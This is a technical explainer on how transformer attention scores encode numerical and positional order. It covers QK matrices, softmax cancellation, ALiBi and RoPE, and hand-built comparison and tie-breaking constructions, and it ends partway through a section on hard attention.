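# How Attention Scores Encode Order: Comparing Token Values and Positions

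## How an attention head scores tokens, and what it means to compare them

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes sequences. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or numbers. Most of the network then works on one position in the sequence at a time, but attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. How much an earlier position contributes depends on a single number, its attention score.

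These scores can reflect two kinds of order: the numerical order of tokens that stand for numbers, and the order in which tokens appear in the sequence. A head needs the first to pick out the largest number in a list, and the second to pick out the latest occurrence of a word. It must compute both using the dot product of two vectors.

### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer stores a learned vector, the embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. These vectors are the rows of the embedding matrix $W_E$. The simplest designs add a second vector that depends only on position, so the vector at position $i$ starts as $x_i = e_i + p_i$, the token's embedding plus the position's. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Attention layers and MLPs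 both write to it. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, and an MLP is a feed-forward layer that handles each position separately.

A head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, $W_K$ turns the vector at position $j$ into a key $k_j$, and $W_V$ turns it into a value $v_j$. The score of key $j$ for query $i$ is

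$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. In a language model a causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j > i$, so that no position receives information from tokens that come after it. The softmax function turns what remains into positive weights that sum to 1:

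$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Suppose four visible positions score 2, 5, 1 and 5. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.02, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.48. The ratio of two weights is $e^{s_{ij} - s_{ij'}}$, so a position that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores five points higher gets about 148 times.

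### The QK matrix and the OV matrix

Substitute the definitions of query and key into the score and, with vectors written as rows, the numerator becomes $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$. Leave position aside for a moment and consider the first layer, where $x_i$ is just a row of $W_E$. All possible pairs of query token and key token then fit in one table:

$$\text{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^\top W_E^\top$$

The row gives the query token, the column the key token, and the entry their score before scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. This table can be computed from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) write it in this form in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns, so they write the same object with the transposes in different places.

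A companion table, the OV matrix $W_E W_V W_O W_U$, shows how attending to each token affects the model's output. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into one output score per vocabulary token. A head whose OV matrix has large entries on the diagonal copies tokens, so attending to "47" raises the output score of "47". The first table shows where a head attends, and the OV matrix shows what effect the attended token has. Both must be right for a head to solve a comparison task.

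With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the QK matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank cannot exceed the dimension of the head's queries and keys, which is typically 64 or 128. A head therefore cannot score every pair of tokens independently, and any ordering it applies to numbers must fit within those few dimensions.

The table is also complete only in the first layer. In later layers, the residual stream contains the outputs of earlier layers as well as the embedding. The score is still bilinear, meaning linear in the query-side vector and in the key-side vector separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) uses this to break the scores of a deep model into sums of pairwise contributions. But those contributions come from features the model computes internally, which a table over raw tokens misses.

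### Four parts of a score

Now put position back. With $M = W_Q W_K^\top$, the numerator $(e_i + p_i)\,M\,(e_j + p_j)^\top$ multiplies out into four terms.

| Part | Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| token-token | $e_i M e_j^\top$ | query token and key token |
| token-position | $e_i M p_j^\top$ | query token and key position |
| position-token | $p_i M e_j^\top$ | query position and key token |
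| position-position | $p_i M p_j^\top$ | query position and key position |

For a given query, $e_i$ and $p_i$ are constant. The token-token and position-token parts then depend only on the key's token, and together they form the match term. The token-position and position-position parts depend only on the key's position, and together they form the position term. So for a given query, a first-layer head with added position vectors can only score a key by adding a function of its token to a function of its position.

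Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, simplify the split further. In their one-layer model, only the last position produces the answer, so the query position never changes. They add its position vector to the query embedding and the average position vector to the key embeddings. This leaves one token part and one position part, whose sizes they can compare directly.

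### What softmax cancels

Add the same constant $c_i$ to every score that belongs to query $i$. Each exponential in the softmax formula picks up a factor $e^{c_i}$, in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and the factor divides out:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij} + c_i}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'} + c_i}} = \frac{e^{c_i}\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c_i} \sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}} = \alpha_{ij}$$

Scores of 102, 105, 101 and 105 give the same weights as 2, 5, 1 and 5. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that differences between scores fully determine attention. A term that depends only on the query adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the weights, however large it is.

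Entries in a QK matrix can be compared along a row, where they show which keys one query favours, but not down a column, because each row could carry its own arbitrary offset. A bright row in a plot of the raw matrix may reflect only that offset. Elhage and colleagues flag the problem and say that there is no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

Softmax cancels any term in the score that depends only on the query but keeps terms that depend only on the key, as bias terms show. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, add one constant vector to each query and another to each key. The product $(q_i + b_Q) \cdot (k_j + b_K)$ contains $q_i \cdot b_K$, which is the same for every key and cancels, so *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) concludes that the key bias is redundant. The product also contains $b_Q \cdot k_j$, which varies from key to key and so affects the attention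 weights. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) accounts for both biases by including them in the vectors on either side of $M$, which restores the bilinear form.

*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) deliberately adds a key-only term $b_j$ to the attention score. In the softmax, this term acts as a gate that multiplies the weight of key $j$, before normalisation, by the same factor $e^{b_j}$ for every query.

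### How position gets into the score

Without a position signal, two copies of the same token have the same key in the first layer, so they get the same score from any given query. The mask hides later tokens but does not order the visible ones. Designers have added a position signal in several ways, three of which are relevant here.

**Learned absolute position embeddings** are the vectors $p_i$ used above, one trained for each position up to a maximum length. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, point out that such a model has no vector for positions past that maximum. The vectors affect attention through the three parts of the score that contain a $p$. A similar method uses fixed sine and cosine patterns instead, so that a shift in position rotates the vector. Elhage and colleagues note that $M$ can then undo the rotation for one chosen offset, so that a head prefers,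 for example, the token immediately before the query.

**ALiBi**, short for Attention with Linear Biases, is the method that Press and colleagues propose. It drops position vectors altogether and subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i - j)$$

For simplicity, the formula omits the $\sqrt{d}$, which scales the dot product but not the penalty. The slope $m$ is a constant that the designers set for each head before training. With eight heads, the slopes run $\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{4}, \ldots, \tfrac{1}{256}$. At the steepest slope, a key ten tokens back loses 5 points from its score, so it gets about 1/148 of the weight of an equally good match at the query's own position. At the shallowest slope, it loses 0.04 points and gets 96% of that match's weight.

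The cancellation rule simplifies ALiBi. The penalty $-m(i-j)$ equals $mj - mi$, and $-mi$ is the same for every key, so it cancels. This leaves a bonus of $m$ points for each step to the right, whatever the query.

**Rotary position encoding (RoPE)** leaves the sum alone and turns the vectors. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of modern transformers. The model groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates the query's arrow by an angle $i\theta$ and the key's arrow by $j\theta$. If the angle from key to query was $\varphi$ before the rotation, it is $\varphi + (i-j)\theta$ afterwards, and the pair contributes

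$$|q|\,|k| \cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\theta\big)$$

to the dot product. Only the distance $i-j$ appears. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) puts it in its own notation, position enters in relative form and the length of the vectors does not change.

Each pair rotates at its own speed $\theta$, which in the standard setup falls geometrically across pairs from 1 radian per position to nearly 1/10,000. If the fastest pair's query and key arrows have length 1 and point the same way before rotation, the pair contributes 1 to the score at distance 0, then 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99 at distances 1, 2 and 3, and 0.96 at distance 6. Each pair's contribution oscillates with distance, and the sum over all pairs depends on how the head spreads its queries and keys across them.

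The four-part split fails under RoPE because position multiplies the match instead of adding a separate term. Each distance $j-i$ has its own QK matrix in the token basis, $W_E W_Q R_{j-i} W_K^\top W_E^\top$, where $R_{j-i}$ is the combined rotation. Kamath and colleagues similarly note of their own method that, with rotary encoding, scores depend on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

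### Three comparisons

To find the largest number in 12, 47, 5, 30, a head at the last position should attend to 47. Gross and colleagues call this task Max-of-K and train their models on it with four integers between 0 and 63. A preference that depends only on the key is enough, because if the score rises steadily with the number the key represents, the largest number scores highest for every query.

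Urdshals and Urdshals train models to sort, on sequences such as 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8, where the sorted list follows the separator SEP. The head should follow the next-larger rule, which is to attend to the smallest key above the query. When the model has just written 3, the head should attend to 5, so key 5 must score higher than key 8. When it has just written 5, the head should attend to 8, so the ranking must reverse. A score that depends only on the key cannot produce both rankings, and adding a query-only term does not help, since softmax removes it. The score must therefore contain an interaction between the query and key values.

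In the flip-flop language, an example in *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), the symbol after "read" must repeat the symbol after the most recent "write". After "write 0, write 1, read", the right answer is 1. Both "write" tokens match equally well, so the position term has to break the tie. Theorists idealise this selection as hard attention, which puts all weight on one top-scoring position. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a leftmost version that takes the earliest of the tied positions and a rightmost version that takes the latest. For the scores 2, 5, 1, 5, leftmost attention selects position 2 and rightmost attention selects position 4.

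Softmax only approximates either choice. A bonus of 0.1 points per position lifts the tied scores to 5.2 and 5.4, so the later match gets only 1.22 times the weight of the earlier one. A bonus of 5 points per position separates them clearly, but then a fifth token with a match score of only 1 reaches a total of 26 and beats the correct match's 25. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) warns that in exact constructions, too, a tie-breaking term must not be so large that a worse match overtakes the best one.

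The same need arises in ordinary text. Kamath and colleagues study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage about "Aunt Sally". They note that if the passage mentioned several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title, but they don't determine how position affects attention in that case.

### Probes and patches

In a one-layer model, researchers can often tell what a head compares from its QK matrix. In a large pretrained model, where queries and keys depend on many earlier layers, they also use two indirect methods. A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the size of a number, from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be read, but not that any attention head uses it. Activation patching replaces part of the internal state with the corresponding part from a run on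 a different input, to test whether that part has a causal effect on the output.

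## Score functions that compare token values: constructions

A construction is a set of weights chosen by hand and proven to perform a given task. It shows what a head could compute, though training may never find those weights. In the constructions below, each token represents an integer, and the scores do not depend on position. The formulas omit the factor $\sqrt{d}$ because rescaling the weights can account for it.

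### The maximum needs one dimension

Give every key a single coordinate equal to its number, $k_j = x_j$, and every query the same constant, $q_i = c$. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = c\,x_j$$

All rows of the QK matrix are identical, and every query gives its highest score to the largest number. The single coordinate is a token's projection onto a size direction in key space. This projection rises steadily with the token's numeric value. If the coefficient $c$ is negative, the smallest number gets the highest score instead.

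The constant also sets the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. In the list 12, 47, 5, 30 with $c = 1$, the margin is 17 and the 47 gets practically all the weight. If 46 replaces the 30, the margin falls to 1 and the weight on the 47 falls to 73%. For the same weight, a longer list needs a larger margin. Against 99 copies of 46, a single 47 gets about 80% of the weight at a margin of 6 and 99.6% at a margin of 10.

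The head's output must also identify the number it selected, which requires more dimensions than the scoring. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) proves that one head and a linear classifier can compute the minimum of any list of integers between 1 and $M$. Each integer gets a value vector of $\lceil 8 \ln M \rceil$ entries (56 for $M = 1000$), all $+1$ or $-1$, and any two of these vectors differ in at least a quarter of their entries. If the minimum receives a share $p$ of the attention, the output is $p$ times its value vector plus $1 - p$ times a mixture of the others. The dot products of the output with each value vector then identify the minimum whenever $p$ exceeds 0.8. If the minimum appears more than once, the copies have the same value vector, so $p$ is their combined share. Negating the scores gives the maximum instead.

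### Why "key minus query" fails

The obvious way to bring the query into the score is to subtract its value from the key's, which gives a difference $x_j - x_i$ that is positive when the key is larger. Two coordinates are enough to compute this difference, since the query vector $(1, -x_i)$ and the key vector $(x_j, 1)$ have the dot product $x_j - x_i$. For query 4 and keys 7, 2, 9 and 4, the scores are 3, −2, 5 and 0, so only the larger keys, 7 and 9, score above zero.

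But softmax has no threshold at zero, and it cancels $-x_i$ like any other query-only term, so the weights depend only on $x_j$. The head therefore follows the maximum rule again and doesn't test whether a value is larger than the query. It gives 9 about 87% of the weight and 7 about 12%. For query 8 the scores become −1, −6, 1 and −4, but the weights are the same.

Multiplying instead of subtracting avoids the cancellation, because the effect of $x_j$ on the score $x_i x_j$ depends on $x_i$. But among positive queries, changing $x_i$ only changes how sharply attention concentrates on the largest key. Any head whose queries and keys have one coordinate each has a similar limit. Its score is a product $a(x_i)\,b(x_j)$, so the sign of $a(x_i)$ determines whether the key with the largest or smallest $b$ scores highest. In a list that contains every number, such a head can select only two different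 keys, while the next-larger rule requires a different key for almost every query.

### The next-larger rule

One construction compares the digits 0 to 9 using ten coordinates, also numbered 0 to 9. The query is one-hot, with a 1 in the coordinate that matches its value. The key has a 1 in every coordinate numbered below its value and 0 elsewhere, so key 7 has 1s in coordinates 0 to 6. The dot product equals the key's entry at the query's value, which is 1 if the key is larger and 0 otherwise. For example, query 4 scores 1 with keys 7 and 9, and 0 with keys 2 and 4.

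This finds the larger keys but does not rank them. An eleventh coordinate adds a penalty on size, the same for every query:

$$s_{ij} = 20\,[x_j > x_i] - 2\,x_j$$

The score 20·[k > q] − 2k makes query q attend mostly to the smallest key k that is larger than q. The bracket equals 1 if k > q and 0 otherwise. The penalty 2k separates consecutive keys by two points. The bonus must exceed the largest possible difference in penalty, which is the 18 points between keys 0 and 9. With a bonus of 20, key 9 still scores 2 points more than key 0 when it is the only larger key. For query 4 and keys 7, 2, 9 and 4, the scores are 6, −4, 2 and −8, and token 7 gets about 98% of the attention.

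The rule fails for query 9 because no key is larger. No key gets the bonus, and the scores are −14, −4, −18 and −8. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so the head still has to attend to something, and it puts 98% of its weight on 2, the smallest number in the list.

The repair is to give it somewhere harmless to attend. A separator token whose key is the zero vector scores 0 with every query:

| Query | Key 7 | Key 2 | Key 9 | Key 4 | Separator | Winner |
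|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | −4 | 2 | −8 | 0 | 7, with 98% |
| 7 | −14 | −4 | 2 | −8 | 0 | 9, with 88% |
| 9 | −14 | −4 | −18 | −8 | 0 | separator, with 98% |

The separator must score higher than every key that is not larger than the query and lower than every key that is. With the numbers 1 to 9, larger keys score at least 2 and all others at most −2, so a separator score of 0 is midway between them. A key of value 0 would tie with that separator, so a vocabulary that includes zero needs a separator score of 1, which leaves a margin of one point on each side. Even a two-point margin is small, as the 88% in the row for query 7 shows. Doubling every score raises that figure to 98%.

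The separator can also start a sorted list. If its query is the one-hot vector for 0, every number from 1 upwards gets the bonus, and the smallest gets the highest score. Because the inequality is strict, the head skips repeated numbers. In 3, 3, 5, it attends from the first 3 directly to 5.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) builds a similar fallback into every attention layer, with a "null" key whose value is the output when nothing matches. Training can also produce something like the next-larger rule. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes sorting transformers whose attention follows a "look just above" strategy.

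### Nearest-value lookup

A head can also search for the key closest to a target number $t$. The query is $(t, 1)$, the key is $(2x_j, -x_j^2)$, and their dot product is a parabola in the key's number:

$$s_{ij} = 2t\,x_j - x_j^2 = t^2 - (x_j - t)^2$$

Here the cancellation is useful because softmax removes $t^2$, which depends only on the query, and leaves minus the squared distance to the target. With $t = 4$ and keys 7, 2, 9 and 4, the scores including $t^2$ are 7, 12, −9 and 16, so the exact match scores highest. With $t = 8$, keys 7 and 9 tie at 63.

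The lookup cannot replace the next-larger rule. Suppose the current number is 4 and the target is one higher, $t = 5$. The scores are 21, 16, 9 and 24, so the head selects 4 again, which is one unit from the target, instead of 7, which is two units away. Setting the target one higher works only if that next integer is in the list.

*The Transformer Cookbook* credits this lookup to Barceló and colleagues (2024), who used it to retrieve positions. In that setting the keys are the integers $j$ from 1 to $n$, all of them present, and no ties arise. Yang and colleagues bound the error when a softmax head uses the lookup to retrieve the number $j$ itself. With scores $\gamma(2tj - j^2)$ and $\gamma \ge 1$, the output differs from the right answer by at most

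$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,e^{-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 3$ that is 0.075, small enough that rounding gives the right integer. The bound does not grow with the length of the list, because the scores fall by $\gamma$, $4\gamma$ and $9\gamma$ at distances 1, 2 and 3, and distant keys therefore contribute almost nothing even if their values are large. For scores that fall by at least $\gamma$ with each step, Yang and colleagues' general bound is $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest retrieved value. That bound would grow with $n$ here, so the parabola needed a separate proof.

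### Dimensions, margin and numerical range

Looking up one of $N$ integers by exact match is the simplest comparison, and it already shows what a designer has to trade. The *Cookbook* collects four encodings for it:

| Encoding | Width | Margin | Largest key entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot vectors | grows as $N$ | 1 | 1 |
| almost orthogonal vectors | grows as $\log N$ | 1/2, if dot products may be off by 1/4 | below 1 |
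| layernorm hash | constant | shrinks as the numbers grow | below 1.5 |
| parabola | constant | 1 | $N^2$ |

The almost orthogonal vectors have random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width. They save space only for large $N$. For 1,000 integers and a tolerance of 1/4, the *Cookbook*'s recipe needs about 1,460 coordinates, while the one-hot code needs 1,000. The layernorm hash stores $x$ as the direction of the vector $(x, 1, -x, -1)$, scaled to a fixed length. The vectors for large numbers point in nearly the same direction, so the margin between 10 and 11 is only about 0.00016. The parabola keeps its margin at 1 but needs the entry $x^2$, which overflows at $x = 256$ in the IEEE 16-bit format, whose largest value is 65,504.

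A head can always widen its margin by multiplying its queries by a constant, but this also makes its scores larger. The margin it needs grows with the number of tokens. For $n$ tokens and a margin $\gamma$, the soft and hard attention weights differ by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total, a bound that the *Cookbook* takes from Edelman and colleagues (2022). If the retrieved values are all 0 or 1, a margin of $\ln 8n$ keeps the error to at most 1/4, which an MLP can then round away. For 1,000 tokens, that margin is about 9.

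Order is harder to represent in few dimensions than the maximum. For $N$ numbers, the table showing whether each key is larger than each query has ones on one side of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its rank is $N - 1$. For the numbers 0 to 999, the rank is 999, far more than the 64 or 128 dimensions of a typical head. Such a head cannot represent the exact table, so it would have to use scores that put the keys in the right order.

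In exact arithmetic, two dimensions are enough for that. Take the score

$$s_{ij} = (x_j - x_i)\,3^{\,x_i - x_j}$$

which is the dot product of the query $(3^{x_i}, -x_i 3^{x_i})$ and the key $(x_j 3^{-x_j}, 3^{-x_j})$. It is positive for larger keys and shrinks as they move further above the query. For an equal key it is zero, and for smaller keys it is negative. For query 4 the keys 7, 9, 4 and 2 score 0.111, 0.021, 0 and −18, which is the order the next-larger rule requires.

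However, the margins are tiny, and 7 gets only 36% of the weight. Guaranteeing a four-point gap between the highest and second-highest scores for every pair of digits requires multiplying the scores by 8,748, which makes the lowest one less than −1.5 billion. The eleven-dimensional construction reaches the same margin with constants of 40 and 4, and its scores stay between −36 and 36.

### Comparisons as programs: RASP and Tracr

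In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language for constructions of this kind. Its `select` operation takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as `<`, `==` or `>`, and returns a table marking which keys each query selects. The `aggregate` operation then averages a sequence of values over the selected keys, or returns a default if no key is selected. Together, the two operations describe one attention head in which selected keys share a high score and all others have a strongly negative one. In RASP, every position can attend to the whole sequence. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines RASP-L, a restricted variant for models whose positions cannot attend to later tokens.

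With `select(tokens, tokens, >)` on 7, 2, 9, 4, the query 4 selects both 7 and 9, and averaging them gives 8, which is not in the list. This happens because `select` compares each key with the query but doesn't penalize larger keys. In an appendix, Weiss and colleagues sketch a theoretical operation, `select_best`, that keeps only the highest-scoring selected key. They introduce it for matching brackets, but it also gives the next-larger rule if the selector is "key larger than query" and the score is minus the key.

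Their sorting program does not need it, because the program sorts by counting. For each token, one head selects all the smaller tokens, and the number selected is that token's place in the sorted list, counting from zero. In 7, 2, 9, 4 the counts are 2, 0, 3 and 1. A second head then uses an equality test to move each token to its place. Attention produces averages, so the program has to recover each count from an average. This takes only one head if the input starts with a beginning-of-sequence token that every query also selects. If a query selects $w$ other tokens, the beginning token receives a weight of $1/(1+w)$, from which an MLP recovers $w$. For the token 9, the weight is 1/4 and the count is 3. Without a beginning-of-sequence token, the program still works, but counting takes two heads.

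*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It writes a comparison directly into the QK matrix, with a 1 where the comparison holds and a 0 where it fails, and multiplies every entry by 100. If the beginning-of-sequence token is used as a fallback, it gets 1/2 before the scaling. Selected keys then score 100, the beginning-of-sequence token 50 and the rest 0. Nearly all the attention is shared among the selected keys, or goes to the beginning-of-sequence token if no key is selected. This is the same method as the separator repair, with a margin of 50 points on each side.

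Tracr accepts only one-hot keys and queries for its heads, so comparing token values takes one dimension per possible value. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting model into a smaller residual stream, the model kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compressed model seemed to have replaced the one-hot code for a token's target position with a single numerical coordinate. Only the compression matrix was trained, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a model would learn with all its weights trained, but it suggests that gradient descent does not arrive at a one-hot code when dimensions are scarce.

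Combining comparisons is also harder in weights than in RASP. To require two conditions at once, a designer can add their tables, so that keys meeting both score 2 and all others at most 1. The same sum fails for "either condition", because softmax then puts nearly all the weight on keys that meet both, leaving little for keys that meet only one. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, no QK matrix can implement "either condition" when the two conditions depend on separate variables.

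The RASP sorting program runs into this limit with duplicates, because it counts keys that are smaller than the query, or equal to it and earlier in the sequence. Tracr gets around this by adding a small multiple of the position to each number before sorting. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026) uses the same idea on sequences of zeros and ones, with a score of $i \cdot n - x_i \cdot n^2$ that ranks keys by value first and by position second.

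### Comparison in an MLP

An MLP has no softmax, so subtraction works there. Most MLPs are built from units such as ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them make a "greater than zero" test in the *Cookbook*:

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

This function is 0 when $z \le 0$ and 1 when $z \ge \varepsilon$. With $z = x_j - x_i$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, it tests exactly whether $x_j > x_i$ for integers. For example, if $x_i = 4$, it gives 1 for $x_j = 7$ and 0 for $x_j = 2$. The maximum of two numbers can also be computed exactly, as $\max(x, y) = x + \text{ReLU}(y - x)$.

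The test returns a fraction for inputs between 0 and $\varepsilon$. This matters when a model stores a count as a share of the sequence length $n$, because neighbouring counts then differ by only $1/n$ and no fixed $\varepsilon$ works for every length. As one remedy, the *Cookbook* describes clipping the differences to a tiny range and using layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, to enlarge them to $\pm 1$.

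The MLP is also limited to working on one position at a time, so it can compare only numbers that attention has already brought there. Each comparison needs its own units, whereas a single head can pick the largest of any number of keys if that key's score exceeds the others by a large enough margin.

Yang and colleagues use both parts to test whether one count in a sequence is smaller than another. A head with equal scores at every position computes each count as a fraction of the positions seen so far. A parabola head then looks up the integer count that the fraction represents. The fraction and the accompanying 1 are both divided by the position $i$, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor without moving the peak. The construction must therefore scale the scores back up by a factor of $n$. Finally, an MLP subtracts one count from the other and applies the threshold. The lookup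 errors add up to at most 1/4, and the MLP rounds the result to exactly 0 or 1.

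## Position terms that select the latest or earliest match: constructions and limits

The constructions in the last section do not use position, so they cannot choose between equal matches. The flip-flop task requires that choice because only the latest "write" holds the right answer. A position term for this task must give equal matches different scores without raising a non-match above them.

### Three tie-breaking formulas

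Yang and colleagues prove that three such terms work with ordinary softmax. Their formulas apply to a sequence of length $n$ in which the match term $s_j$ of every match is at least 1 point above that of every non-match. The designer chooses a number $\gamma$, which controls how sharply the head separates neighbouring matches. Take $n = 8$ and $\gamma = 2$, with $s_j = 1$ at positions 3 and 6 and $s_j = 0$ elsewhere:

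| Selects | Score of key $j$ | Match at 3 | Match at 6 | Best non-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| latest | $2\gamma n\,(s_j + \frac{j}{2n})$ | 38 | 44 | 16 |
| earliest | $2\gamma n\,(s_j - \frac{j}{2n})$ | 26 | 20 | −2 |
| latest | $\gamma n^2\,(s_j - \frac{1}{j})$ | 85.3 | 106.7 | −16 |

The top formula expands to $2\gamma n\,s_j + \gamma j$. Here a match adds 32 to the score, and each step to the right adds 2. Position 6 therefore scores 6 higher than position 3 and gets $e^6$, or about 400, times its weight. Changing the sign of the position term gives position 3 the larger weight by the same factor.

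The formula with $1/j$ suits language models, which generate text without access to its final length. A query at position $i$ can attend to only $i$ keys, so $i$ can replace $n$, and the model multiplies the query by $i^2$. The model can also compute $1/j$ once an earlier step has marked the first token. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the $j$ visible positions and retrieves the marker gets exactly $1/j$. But late positions have nearly equal values of $1/j$ (those for positions 7 and 8 differ by only 1/56), so this formula needs a factor of $n^2$ where the others need $n$.

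With any of the three formulas, the score falls by at least $\gamma$ with each step away from the winner, in both directions. By the general bound from the last section, the head's output therefore differs from that of exact hard attention by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest retrieved value. A position $k$ steps from the winner gets at most $e^{-k\gamma}$ times the winner's weight, and these factors have a finite sum however long the sequence is. If the retrieved values are all 0 or 1, $\gamma = 3$ keeps the error below 0.2, and an MLP can round it away.

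The same requirement explains the factor of 2 in $2\gamma n$. In the hardest case, the only match is at position 1 and there is a non-match at position $n$. The position term adds $\gamma(n-1)$ more to the non-match's score than to the match's, and the match must still score $\gamma(n-1)$ higher overall, so it has to be worth at least $2\gamma(n-1)$.

*The Transformer Cookbook* separates tie-breaking from scaling up the scores, which these formulas do together. Under idealised attention that splits its weight equally among tied keys, a bounded term such as $j/n$ or $-1/j$, multiplied by the gap between matches and non-matches, breaks every tie without letting a non-match outscore a match. The scores need to be scaled up only when softmax replaces this idealised attention.

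Besides looking up a stored symbol, a head that finds the latest match can tell whether a quotation is still open. It gives a match score of 1 to every opening or closing quotation mark, attends to the latest, and retrieves 1 if that mark opens a quotation. Yang and colleagues study the general question of whether one condition has held since another last occurred.

Most language models use a mask that lets each position attend to itself, so a head that scores keys only by recency selects the current token. To select the token just before it, Yang and colleagues use two heads. One scores even positions higher and the other scores odd positions higher, and both break ties by selecting the rightmost position. At position 7 the even head selects position 6, and at position 8 the odd head selects position 7. An MLP then keeps the output of the correct head.

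### Why the scale has to grow with length

Each formula contains a quantity that grows with the sequence length $n$. Yang and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Hahn (2020). The theorem covers softmax transformers whose weights do not depend on $n$, whose position vectors stay bounded, and whose other operations have outputs that change at a bounded rate as their inputs change. In such a transformer, changing one input token changes any output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$.

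When attention scores are bounded, the largest weight a single key can receive shrinks toward zero as the number of keys grows. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, for example, a key can lead the others by at most 10 points. That lead gives it about 96% of the weight among 1,000 keys, but only about 2% among a million. In the flip-flop task, changing the symbol after the latest "write" must flip the answer at any length, so no transformer of this kind can solve the task for all lengths with a fixed gap between its outputs for 0 and 1.

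A construction therefore has to break one of Hahn's assumptions. Yang and colleagues either let entries of the position vectors grow with $n$ or divide the scores by a temperature of $1/n$ before the softmax, which multiplies them by $n$. They argue that a factor growing more slowly than $n$ should not be enough. Other constructions round intermediate results or use layer normalisation to enlarge small differences.

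In a real model with a maximum length, a large fixed scale could also select the latest or earliest match. Whether trained heads reach such a scale is an empirical question.

### Match bonus against recency slope

Suppose a head gives each match a fixed bonus of 10 points and subtracts 0.1 points for each token of distance. A match $d$ tokens back scores $10 - 0.1d$, and an unmatched current token scores 0. The match therefore scores lower than the current token once it is more than 100 tokens back.

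A match loses most of the attention before its score falls to that of the current token, because the other unmatched tokens also take a share. In a long text, the unmatched tokens together have about 10.5 times the weight of the current token alone. A match 50 tokens back still gets 93% of the attention, but one 76 tokens back gets about half, and one 100 tokens back gets only 9%.

A gentler slope extends this reach but makes the head worse at telling matches apart. At 0.1 points per token, the later of two adjacent matches gets only 1.1 times the weight of the earlier one. The matches must be 22 tokens apart before the later one gets nine times as much. The slopes in ALiBi, the distance penalty that Press and colleagues proposed, show the trade-off for the same 10-point bonus:

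| Slope (points per token) | Match ties with an unmatched current token at | Spacing at which the later match gets 9 times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20 tokens | about 4 tokens |
| 1/16 | 160 tokens | about 35 tokens |
| 1/256 | 2,560 tokens | about 560 tokens |

Changing the slope scales both distances by the same factor, so their ratio stays at about 4.6. Only a larger bonus improves the ratio. To separate adjacent matches by a factor of nine and still reach back 100 tokens, a head needs a bonus of at least 220 points. If two heads have different slopes, one can find the latest of several nearby matches and the other can find an isolated match far away, but neither can find the latest of two adjacent matches 1,000 tokens back.

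### Rightmost attention can imitate leftmost attention, but not the reverse

With hard attention, scale doesn't matter, so the two tie-breaking directions can be compared on their own. *Unique Hard Attention* compares them under three assumptions. Numbers have fixed precision, meaning they use the same number of bits at every sequence length. The model has no position encodings. The mask is strict, so each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself.

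Rightmost attention can find the earliest match in two steps. In the first step, every position looks for the latest match before it and records whether there is one. With matches again at positions 3 and 6, positions 1 to 3 record "no" and positions 4 to 8 record "yes". In the second step, the head looks for a match that recorded "no". Only position 3 qualifies, so there is no tie to break.

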